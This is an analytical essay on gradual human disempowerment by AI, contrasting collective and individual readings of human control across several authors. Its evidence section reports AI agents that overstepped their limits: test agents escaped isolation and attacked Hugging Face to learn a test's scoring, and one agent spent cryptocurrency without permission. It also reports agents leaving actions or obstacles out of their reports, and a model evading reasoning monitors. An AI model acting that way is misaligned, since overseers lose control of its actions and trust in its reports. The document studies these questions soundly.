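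Kulveit's reply was about what it means to be in charge. Britain collects taxes in the name of the monarch, who once had considerable say over them and now has almost none. In the same way, a government's AIs might serve the state while ministers merely signed what the AIs produced. If the AIs served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects that both citizens and the state would fight that change.

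Another participant objected that British kings didn't lose power so quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and Parliament's supporters later drove out James II. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. If leaders lost power to AI like that, it would look more like the violent takeover that other writers fear than a gradual slide. Davidson himself asked why ministers wouldn't notice that they were losing control of their AIs and adjust the AIs' goals.

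Davidson had suggested that people could get AIs to invest for them. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. An optimist answered that AIs would be barred from these investments at least as often as people, so the rule would favour the humans who were allowed to invest. This is a good defence of the claim that humans, as opposed to AIs, would own the wealth, but it doesn't support the claim that each person could protect herself by investing.

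Even a small group of leaders might not agree. One critic pointed out that there is often no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperating. A leader might also knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and each leader who took such a deal would put pressure on the rest.

Davidson had worked out a version of the pessimists' case himself. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of executives and officials who would all have to cooperate. In his scenario, country 1 wants its AI to check that country 2's AI will keep a promise, but country 2 refuses to open its systems to an AI that nobody has checked either. Companies sell AIs that flatter their customers, and people adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected,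 especially if AI was somewhat misaligned, but still thought that changes this large were unlikely.

### Protection by law

Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2025, suggested that humanity's gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be a good thing. He compared this to the industrial revolution, when the European aristocracy lost influence but individual aristocrats weren't necessarily worse off and many other people gained. AIs might be like those other people, with interests that also deserve consideration.

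He thinks the law could protect people "even if AI systems collectively become more powerful than humans". People would keep their property and live off it, much as pensioners live off savings. He points out that each of us is already far weaker than all other humans combined, yet we don't live in fear that they will all rob us, because laws protect us.

Barnett's claim is distributive, and it is about safety and wealth more than control. He gives up the collective reading at the outset and does not rely on it later. But his comparison between the individual today and humanity in the future is less exact than it looks. A person who relies on the law today lives among others who also rely on it and have their own reasons to keep it, and she can vote with them to change it. In Barnett's future, the stronger party would have to keep respecting laws that protect the weaker one, and it isn't clear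 who could repair those laws if they failed.

Ian Turner made a sharper version of this objection in the same thread. He asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats, and what would happen if AIs got a better return on capital than people did.

Suppose people start with 90% of all capital and earn 4% a year, while AIs start with 10% and earn 8%, and everyone reinvests everything. The AIs catch up after t years, where

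9 × 1.04^t = 1.08^t,

which gives t ≈ 58. By then, people's wealth has grown almost tenfold. Each of them could be far richer than before, with all her legal rights intact, in a world where AIs were about to own most things. Barnett might not mind. Someone who wanted humanity to steer the economy would.

An optimist could reply, as Davidson does, that people would have AIs investing for them and needn't accept the lower return. Governments could also tax the AIs' income. Both answers are reasonable, but the tax depends on whether people still have enough joint power to impose it.

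Duvenaud also used the example of the aristocrats, in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. The aristocrats owned land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly failed to share in the new wealth. Barnett could accept all this. He sees a group losing power without much harm to its members, whereas Duvenaud sees a group that should have been able to protect its position but didn't.

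The law Barnett relies on would also have to be written. In an earlier post, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expected that some AIs would be unaligned and seek autonomy, and he proposed giving them legal freedoms so that they had less reason to deceive people. Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, has published a proposal to give AIs basic private-law rights, above all the right to make contracts. Countries and people with conflicting goals already trade instead of fighting, and contracts might let people and AIs do the same.

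In Salib and Goldstein's (2026) game-theoretic models, existing law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best move is to disempower the other permanently. If the models are right, Barnett's peaceful future depends on legislators changing the law in time. That would be a collective act by humans, so even his modest claim about individuals requires some collective control at the beginning.

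### Agents that vote

Some proposals centre on the bridge. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate trained on her political views, moral intuitions and spending priorities. The delegates would read every bill and vote on it, "each AI agent voting per its owner's preferences". Each citizen could decide how much freedom to give her delegate and step in whenever she liked.

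Lavi says the scheme would increase "the agency of individual citizens, and of 'the public' as an aggregate group". The votes connect the two, because they are supposed to decide the law. Having a better AI gives nobody an extra vote, so the scheme also limits one of the inequalities that worry Kulveit. A company's AI could still mislead the delegates. Lavi recognizes that the delegates would depend on digital media full of misinformation, and she wants a constitution that is hard to change.

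This connects the two readings only within a state. Even if each of the ten states became a perfect democracy of this kind, with its citizens controlling its laws together, each electorate would still face the same temptation to hand over military decisions. Someone also has to write the bills that the delegates vote on, and whoever sets the order of the votes may have a lot of influence, as with the committee choosing between a clinic, a school and a park.

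Lavi thinks the most pressing problem is getting started. Only a powerful central authority could set up the system, and it would then have to give its power away. People who work hard to gain power usually want to keep it, so she calls the plan speculative and even "paradoxical". She answers only with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that the chance of success is slight but would be zero if nobody developed the idea. In this unusually frank account, she also concedes that giving people AIs and waiting would not bring the system about.

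She cites a similar idea in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, a 2025 paper by Bullock, Hammond and Krier, which lists personal AI agents advocating for citizens as a speculative possibility, "driving more Pareto-efficient outcomes". An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The ten states' −7 is not Pareto-efficient, since all of them prefer 0, so agents that reliably reached efficient bargains would get the states out of the trap. The assumption that agents would reach such bargains is a substantial bridging premise. But efficiency doesn't require that power be shared. A world in which one man owns everything can be efficient if any improvement for others would make him worse off.

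Divya Siddarth, who runs the Collective Intelligence Project, is more explicit about what is missing. In *AI + Democracy*, a talk from December 2025, Siddarth (2025) described personal agents as "democratic infrastructure" that would help people choose, negotiate and leave arrangements they disliked. She wants tests of how faithfully the agents represent people in different countries, and audits that take little effort, since people don't love taking part in things. She also says that agents will need structures for coordinating, which she treats as an open problem rather than something good agents would supply by themselves.

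That problem grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while a million form about 500 billion. Siddarth also raises the possibility that elections and markets could survive while the important decisions moved elsewhere. No improvement in representation would fix this, because everyone could have a faithful agent in a parliament that no longer decided much.

Companies can make the distributive promise without any of these mechanisms. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* statement of July 2025 promised everyone a personal AI. A company could keep that promise to every adult on Earth even in the scenario with loyal assistants and growing armies. Customers who want a say over the armies would need more than the product, such as Lavi's binding votes or a treaty their governments can enforce.

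## How pessimistic writers use the two readings

Pessimists about gradual disempowerment usually start with the collective reading. They fear that people together will stop steering the economy, culture and the state, even if each person's AI still obeys her. They tend to switch to the distributive reading later, when they describe who would suffer and how much. The switch is legitimate if the writer explains how one loss would cause the other, but not if she treats them as the same loss.

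### What "humans" means in the 2025 paper

Kulveit and colleagues begin their six-claim argument by saying that today's societal systems shape "our collective future" and broadly satisfy human preferences. They end it by saying that humans could become unable to command resources or influence what happens. They don't specify in either claim whether "humans" means each person, most people or everyone together. Their points about jobs, voting, consumption and culture are easier to classify as distributive or collective.

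When pessimistic writers discuss jobs, they mean workers collectively. An economy that depends on human labour doesn't depend on any one worker, and a worker has leverage over her employer only because he needs enough people like her. People as a whole lose almost nothing if software replaces one dispatcher, but they lose the power to strike if it replaces nearly all dispatchers, drivers and clerks. The argument doesn't need a step from individuals to the group, because the leverage already belonged to the group. But if the money that used to go to workers goes to shareholders instead, most people lose influence and a few gain it.

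Voting shows how people could keep control on the distributive reading but lose it on the collective one. Every citizen could still have a vote, and officials could count every vote honestly, while elections had less and less effect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this could happen because a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

Consumers never had equal influence, since a shopper's influence depends on how much she can spend. The collective reading concerns people's combined share of all spending, which can shrink even while each person spends more.

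Culture is the hardest case. Nobody has ever steered a whole culture, so people can hardly lose joint control of it. But they have filtered it, because ideas that nobody adopted died out. Each person could go on choosing her own books and friends long after most new ideas could survive without people adopting them. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI could give states "unprecedented influence over human culture and behavior", which might make it harder for people to coordinate. In that case, a change in individuals would cause a loss of joint power.

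The paper mostly presents people's loss of leverage as a cause of humanity's loss of influence, and its wording is cautious. It says that systems that rely less on people "might drift further from providing what humans want". *Position*, the conference version, says that replacing human labour and thought "can weaken" human control.

Taking part in an institution is still easy to confuse with having influence over it. A clerk who types a ministry's rejection letters takes part in government but has almost no influence on it, except that she might refuse to type them. If an AI replaces her, people lose that possibility. AI's own share of GDP, one of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose, measures who takes part. A rise in it would be evidence that AI is replacing people, but only indirect evidence that people are losing influence.

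### A superintelligence in every pocket

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the paper is right and could have gone further. He divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they have to keep effective control of the future in Phase 2, even though AI outperforms them at nearly everything by a growing margin.

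Zvi grants the optimists their best case, in which everyone has an artificial superintelligence that obeys only its user, while companies and governments have more powerful ones. He then argues that every person, company and government will have to put its AI in charge or lose to others that do. In his view, the best way to achieve a goal X is to give an AI a preference for X and set it free to gather resources. If you hold back, someone who did this for a different goal Y will get Y instead. He concludes that people soon won't be making the decisions "on any level".

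Zvi argues that the distributive reading would start out true and become false, because competition would make each person give up control of her own AI. This argument commits neither of the two fallacies. The ten rulers in the earlier example ended badly but could still tell their AIs to do something else, while the people in Zvi's scenario no longer could.

The weak point in Zvi's argument is the phrase "set free", which can mean that an AI acts without asking or that nobody can redirect it. Asking clearly puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. A defender of the 2025 paper argued online that once AIs can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organization that spends weeks holding a real one is destroying itself. But as Greenblatt replied about the two competing teams, an owner who checks in twice a year and can still change the goal puts her company at almost no disadvantage. Zvi needs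 to explain why owners would lose that ability or never use it. The same defender suggested one reason, that people in charge may feel powerful even as they hand over more and more.

Zvi says explicitly that people would have to act together. He thinks that in the long run they will have influence only if they can "effectively collude against AIs", and that restricting how everyone uses AI would be much harder than agreeing not to develop it. In effect, he accepts that a bridging premise would help and denies that anyone could make it true. He may be right, but he argues mainly from incentives.

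Participants in the online debate disagreed about how many people would have to join in. One argued that people who ignore good advice from their AIs lose influence only once, while those who take it keep theirs. If only 1% of people listened, he or she argued, human control might shrink a hundredfold but wouldn't disappear. Another replied that if half of the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty and the other half think that's stupid, the race goes on. In the world of ten states, five that kept their promise would each end at −5, and the five that handed over decisions would each end at −2. Both participants could be right, because a few people are enough to keep some humans in power even if stopping a race requires nearly everyone.

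### From a smaller share to extinction

Relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, is compatible with a good life for each person, unlike absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, energy and land. A pessimistic writer who starts from relative disempowerment therefore has to explain how it would lead to absolute disempowerment.

Rising land prices could leave people with less land even as they can buy more manufactured goods. Suppose people spend 100 units a year, which is all the spending there is. AI then expands the economy to 2,000 units, of which people spend 400. If prices of manufactured goods stay the same, the average person can buy four times as many of them, although people's share of spending has fallen to 20%. Now suppose that people and AI-run businesses each spend a tenth of their budget on land. Total spending on land rises from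 10 units to 200, but nobody can make more land, so rents rise twentyfold. People's land budget rises only from 10 to 40, so they can afford a fifth of the land they had before.

They could cope by spending more of their income on land or by growing more food per acre. But if the economy grew to 40,000 units while people still had 400, they would get only about 9% of the land even if they spent everything on it:

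400 / (400 + 3,960) ≈ 9%.

A government could reserve farmland for people, provided they still had enough joint power to make it do so. Relative disempowerment may therefore cause absolute disempowerment, but a writer who has shown only the first hasn't shown that anybody will go hungry.

Kulveit and colleagues go further, from disempowerment to extinction. They reason that disempowerment would be global and permanent, and that human flourishing takes "substantial resources in global terms", so the result could plausibly be "human extinction or similar outcomes". But surviving takes far less than flourishing, and humanity is extinct only if every human being is dead. Unlike most things that can happen to humanity, extinction has to happen to each person. A few million people with good land and AIs that obeyed them would prevent it, even if everyone else had starved and nobody was directing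 society as a whole. The argument from collective loss to extinction therefore needs the added premise that nobody, including the rulers and the rich, could keep enough to live on.

The paper also describes outcomes short of extinction. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points to a passage that likens absolutely disempowered people to "cattle in an industrial farm". Industrial farms hold many cattle, so the comparison is compatible with a large human population surviving without power.

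In *Position*, the catastrophe comes "through the permanent disempowerment of humanity". Philosophers usually define an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and permanently losing control could count as one even if nobody died. On that definition, the argument needs only the collective reading. But many readers will take "existential" to mean that everyone dies.

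Zvi predicts that people will lose control, then an increasing share of resources, and that "soon there are no longer any humans around". But he treats the loss of control and extinction as separate events. He thinks humanity may be "drawing dead", a poker term for having a hand that can no longer win, well before anybody dies. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty years away.

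### Losing power to other people

Many of the pessimists' examples describe people losing power to other people. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit again compares states that no longer need their citizens with authoritarian oil states. The reporter concludes that humans would lose "perhaps their greatest leverage against those in power". An autocrat who lives on AI revenue is still a human in control, so humanity has lost no control on the some-people reading. It has lost a great deal on the collective reading, at least where citizens used to have a real say.

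The economist Tyler Cowen noted that Kulveit and colleagues predict that humans will "lose power altogether", which is a stronger claim than that a few rich people will own all the AI. Zvi discusses Cowen's response at length.

One critic of the paper thought concentrated power was more likely than this. One author replied that he had little idea what his own shares were doing, and that many chief executives don't seem to understand most of what goes on in their companies. The critic accepted this but pointed out that companies still mostly serve their shareholders. I think the critic's argument is stronger. Shareholders who understand nothing about a company may still control it, as long as they would notice if the dividends stopped and could replace the board. The paper's argument requires that they also lose that ability.

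The critic then asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, in which nobody is left in charge and AIs end up colonizing the stars with values that no human endorsed while the last people slowly starve. The critic also asked how the shareholders would have lost their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues for AI gods.

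In a separate reply to Greenblatt, a co-author conceded that the paper should perhaps have included power grabs by humans. He added that when change is slow, it is hard to say what counts as a power grab, since founding a company or a political party might qualify. He imagined a government that gives a powerful AI muddled instructions, which rival factions then compete to edit. The AI ends up serving the growth of one power structure, and "the rest of us are permanently marginalized". This is a collective loss, though "the rest of us" suggests that a few people might be doing well.

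Another participant in the discussion gave a single probability of about 40% to a group of outcomes that included gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. This figure is useful to someone who cares about collective control, since all of these outcomes would damage or destroy it, but not to someone who wants to know whether any humans would still be in charge.

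### From "no one steers" to "no one decides"

Cowen asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Zvi answered that humans were never a "single joint entity" in control, but that their preferences and decisions, weighted unequally, had mostly determined what happened. He gives up the idea of humanity as a single agent but keeps a weaker collective claim, that outcomes depended on people and that people could eventually replace systems that failed them badly enough.

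Cowen then proposed to look at "the marginal individual human being" instead of humans in general. Any individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, with or without AI, yet societies rarely gang up on people this way. That is true of individuals, but it doesn't carry over to humanity. A society has little to gain from crushing a lone baker partly because it needs bakers. If it stopped needing human beings at all, every individual would lose that protection at once. Zvi also objects that the paper never assumes AIs would gang up on anybody. They could leave people without influence just by competing with one another.

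The opposite mistake is to go from the claim that nobody steers the whole to the claim that nobody decides anything. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux says that each choice to delegate a decision to AI might make perfect sense, but that thousands or millions of them add up to a situation in which "no human is really deciding anything".

This would follow if AIs took over every decision. If they took over only some, we can infer little about who is in control from the number of decisions delegated. A minister whose staff handle a million benefit claims a year could delegate 999,000 of them to an AI and keep the hardest thousand, along with the power to change the rules. People would then decide only 0.1% of the claims, but the minister might control the system better than when routine cases took up all her staff's time.

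The planning committee in the earlier example approved every house, but nobody decided that the town should have no fields. Boudreaux's worry is reasonable if he means the overall result, or if the delegated decisions include the ones that set the rules for all the others. The fact that millions of decisions are delegated isn't enough to justify it.

Elsewhere in the interview he distinguishes the two readings. He explains that his model is about how people make decisions together, and he says his own agency has grown with AI because he can now write apps and build simulations. Such individual gains are compatible with a decline in humanity's collective abilities.

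His personal precautions work only for individuals. He sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept its answers. This may protect his judgement, but it wouldn't restore a person's role in a decision that an organization had automated. For that problem, he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new model affects human decision-making. He would like to track how often people override AI recommendations. That figure will need careful interpretation, because if people never override an AI, either they may have stopped thinking or the AI may have stopped making mistakes.

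### Forgetting how to make hammers

CBS News first describes digital assistants that take over people's tasks until their users become thoughtless "approvers". A few lines later, it describes the surrender of skills and critical thinking as an existential danger to humanity.

The reporter fills the gap with an invented company, Hammer Co., whose owner likes her workers and has known their families for years. A rival buys Hammer Bots, which work all night and make no mistakes. Customers just want the cheapest hammers, so the owner has to replace her workers or go out of business. The reporter then asks the reader to imagine the same for every company and every job.

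This is a real causal argument, and it resembles the case of the ten states. Each customer gets the cheap hammer she wanted. If most customers are also workers, most of them end up without wages, a result none of them chose. They could have chosen a different result only by acting together, for example through a law.

The step from users' skills to humanity's is weaker. The reporter asks how long it would take people to forget the finer points of making hammers. Most people alive today couldn't forge a hammer, but humanity still knows how because a few people do. The some-people reading applies to knowledge of this kind, so even a large fall in most users' abilities doesn't show that humanity has lost any of it.

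The argument depends on a claim made by Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. She warns that if people don't practise what AI agents do for them, there may come a time when something goes wrong and "there's no human you can point to who can fix it". That would require experts to have lost their skills too. It could happen over a generation, because experts start out as beginners, and beginners' tasks are often the easiest to automate.

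She recommends "strategic friction", which means designing AI systems and workplaces so that people have to take part at set points. Keeping some people skilled this way would be enough for repairs but not for democracy, because a country in which only a few experts can still judge a policy for themselves has already lost much of its collective control.

### Handing over by consent

Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco's AI circles regard a "handover", which pessimists fear, as one of the better outcomes. Humanity would survive in comfort, and a godlike AI would decide where civilization went. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a fully aligned AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity, once "we" had checked its alignment "to our own satisfaction".

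Teslo distinguishes this from successionism, the view that it would be acceptable for something better to replace human beings. She is right to do so, because "humanity stays in control" is false on every reading if humans are extinct. If humans have only handed over control, it might be false just on the collective and some-people readings, since everyone could still have an assistant to do things like book holidays.

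Humanity has no procedure for ceding control, so in practice a company or a government would do it, although "humanity cedes control" sounds as if humanity had decided. If a dozen people switched the AI on, "humanity handed over control" would be true only in the sense that "man landed on the moon" is true. Teslo sees this problem and asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. One could ask the same about Alexander's "we".

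Consent wouldn't remove every objection to a handover. Suppose nine in ten adults voted for one in an honest referendum. The decision would be collective, perhaps more so than any other in history. But it would also be the last collective decision, because the voters' children couldn't change anything, and being in control includes being able to change one's goals. Voters who elect a parliament, by contrast, can replace it a few years later. If people could dismiss the AI by voting again, much of the objection would disappear, although many enthusiasts for handover would probably say that this wasn't a handover.

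Teslo's subtitle refers to "human self-determination", which can mean a person's control over her own life or a people's control over its own government. A handover would by definition end collective self-determination, but individual self-determination might survive if the AI left people free to marry, farm and write poetry as they liked.

She also worries that people will no longer be useful to one another, and that even their relationships will be uncertain. These are serious concerns, but a loss of collective control needn't cause them. A democracy fully in charge of its future could still automate every job, and a benevolent AI ruler could insist on human teachers. Her argument is strongest where she sticks to the collective claim, that people could be well looked after in a civilization "whose direction is no longer ours to decide".

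### Would people fight back?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that gradual scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' leave out collective agency. He says they describe feedback that makes each loss worse but ignore feedback that would slow the process, and that people in them watch society slide towards catastrophe without seriously opposing it.

History makes Jedlička doubt that this would happen. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the people AI threatens are highly skilled and may organize better than earlier workers did. He imagines two hostile blocs, one of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and the other of people it has pushed out.

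He also doubts that the loss would be global. Europe's strict AI laws, the Chinese Communist Party's control over deployment and America's largely voluntary approach are likely to produce different results. This is a fair objection to arguments that move straight from the individual worker to humanity, because groups in between, such as unions, classes and countries, can also act.

I think Jedlička overstates how much Kulveit and colleagues' paper leaves out. They argue that competition and corporate influence could keep people from stopping the process. Jedlička also mentions, as a side issue in the paper, their assumption that AI-enhanced security forces could hold off a revolution. The real disagreement is about whether opposition would succeed.

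People can also resist without being in control. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and that a suppressed revolt can entrench the existing order for decades. A civil war between his two blocs would show that people were still acting, but hardly that humanity was in control. Differences between countries don't show that either. If Europe restricts AI and its rivals don't, Europeans face the same choice as each of the ten states.

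Jedlička's most original suggestion is that predictions of lost control could change the outcome. Depositors who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A pessimist's prediction could also defeat itself, because if enough people came to believe that humanity was about to lose control, they might organize and keep it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, possibly before the AI exists. He admits that nobody can predict when this would happen or how it would turn out.

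A second critic accepts the paper's mechanism but thinks the paper assumes a healthier society than the one we have. The paper describes societal systems as "fairly aligned" with what people want. In a study of 1,779 American policy questions, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the majority generally lost. On the collective reading, Americans may have had much less control before AI than "stays in control" suggests, even if they often got what they wanted because the elites wanted it too.

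Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this in a footnote, where they explain that they are claiming only that AI threatens the alignment that exists, not that present systems are just or fully satisfactory. Zvi, who agrees with their conclusion, thinks these systems are often terrible at giving people what they want. Their argument still holds, because people can lose influence even if they don't have much. But institutions that fail to correct familiar problems are less likely to correct a new one.

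The same critic suspects that society's ability to think is already declining, and cites the share of American adults with the lowest literacy skills, which rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The critic is inferring a decline in society as a whole from a decline among individuals, and concedes that literacy is only one indicator. A country of weaker readers could still have good courts, newspapers and statisticians, though it would be in more trouble if its voters could no longer tell which of them to believe.

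## Evidence about people's control of their own AI systems

The evidence about people's control of their own AI systems comes from small samples, such as a batch of test runs or a few hundred people solving fraction problems, rather than from whole populations. It bears on different distributive claims, because some of it concerns whether AIs obey and some concerns whether the people using them could tell if they didn't.

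### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves, and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages anyway, and about 700 of those then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

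These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. One was Ryan Greenblatt, the optimist about gradual disempowerment. The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Some agents joined in even though they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

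In a sense the agents were doing what OpenAI had asked by trying to pass the test, but they ignored the limits it had set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible.

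The rate of disobedience depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were only a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched, but 58% of those that joined the exchange of messages. Agents with solvable tasks had little reason to disobey, so a low overall rate wouldn't show that agents obey when doing so means failing their task.

The man with the savings directs his AI if he would notice it going wrong and could stop it. OpenAI could stop its agents, but it was late to notice what they were doing. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't understand its significance. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI connected them with the attack only on 20 July.

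The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of what a customer's assistant would do. METR's inquiry was also short, and the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

OpenAI calls the incident evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". If so, the incident counts against the claim that every AI has a person directing it, at least for those nine days. It counts less clearly against the claim that every person directs an AI, since nobody's personal assistant took part. Optimists such as Greenblatt can cite the incident to support their view that misaligned AI is the greater danger. But they also hope to give everyone a loyal AI representative, and an agent that exceeds its instructions would make a poor one. Pessimists about gradual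 disempowerment don't need the incident to make their case, because their argument is meant to hold even if every AI obeys.

More reports followed in the autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, described cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents as critical but had taken months to discover them. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, described a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. In November, according to the German news story *OpenAIs KI-Agent versucht, Mails an Dritte weiterzuleiten* (2026), an agent in training tried to forward emails to third parties, although its task was only to produce a document.

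California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the state alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and made only 27 of those cases public. OpenAI can still contest this in court. If the allegations are right, anyone who counted only published incidents would have missed about two-thirds of the total. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without knowing in how many tests the agents followed their instructions.

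OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was less obedient than the company wanted. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in September that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users about the work it had done. OpenAI found this out before release and acted on it, as a principal in control of its AI would.

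In November, OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. Zvi quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is a serious fault in an AI that somebody has to supervise. If a woman's AI tells her that her tax return is finished, without mentioning that it couldn't find two of her payslips, she has no reason to step in.

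GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi takes the similar alignment scores to mean that developers are losing ground. It is safer to conclude only that if a model can tell when it is being tested, its scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time, which could be better or worse.

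### Users' judgement

An AI can do exactly what its user asks and still leave her worse at judging what to ask for. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, and their two colleagues, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

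AI models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect users' privacy. The models rated how much each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues call this disempowerment "potential" because one can seldom tell from a transcript whether any harm followed. A doctor has similar potential over patients who rely on her, and she may use it well.

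Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software development accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

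The researchers also found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and their actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, since a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then rejected Claude's influence once they recognized it, writing things like "it wasn't me". But most of the users who had adopted distorted beliefs continued to hold them, so they did not yet see anything to regret.

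Users may not correct this on their own. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise came from changes in Claude and how much from changes in who leaves ratings or what they are willing to confide.

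An optimist can point to the low rates and a pessimist to the rise. Neither can easily turn the figures into a claim about every person, because the researchers counted conversations, not people. Suppose someone has 1,000 conversations in a year and each carries the same 0.076% risk. Her chance of having at least one severe case is

1 − 0.99924^1000 ≈ 53%.

But if the cases cluster among a few people in crisis, almost no one else will ever have one. The AI's ratings are also less precise than they might sound, because although more than 95% fell within one level of a human's, the scale had only four levels.

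Judgement also takes practice. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens when people lose an AI they have been using. They ran three randomized experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, one group worked through twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while the other group had no help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The other two experiments followed the same pattern, with reading comprehension replacing fractions in the third.

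| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap of 17 percentage points in the first experiment probably overstates the real difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the AI could ask it for the answers. Exclusions removed only 3% of the AI group and 26% of the other group, which lost more of its weaker members. For the second experiment, the researchers instead used a pretest taken without AI. The gap shrank to 6 points, or about a fifth of a problem per person, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

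In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers. These people solved 65% of the final fraction problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who hadn't used the AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so the results may reflect differences between the people more than effects of the AI. Those who didn't use it also did much better than the group without access, who solved 77%, and the AI can hardly have caused that difference by teaching people who didn't use it.

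The AI in these experiments was perfectly obedient. Someone could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The results suggest that people can lose some independent ability, at least for a few minutes, even when an AI obeys them fully. The researchers tested people immediately after a session of 10 to 15 minutes, so it is unknown whether the loss lasts. Pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so people had little reason to persist.

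Liu and colleagues present their findings as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. Pessimists can cite them to support one step in their argument, that people who stop practising a skill may become worse at checking an AI's work. The experiments don't show that a society is losing control. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Losing the ability to use fractions may be different, because a borrower who can't use them may not notice that her AI has miscalculated the interest on a loan.

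### Feeling more capable

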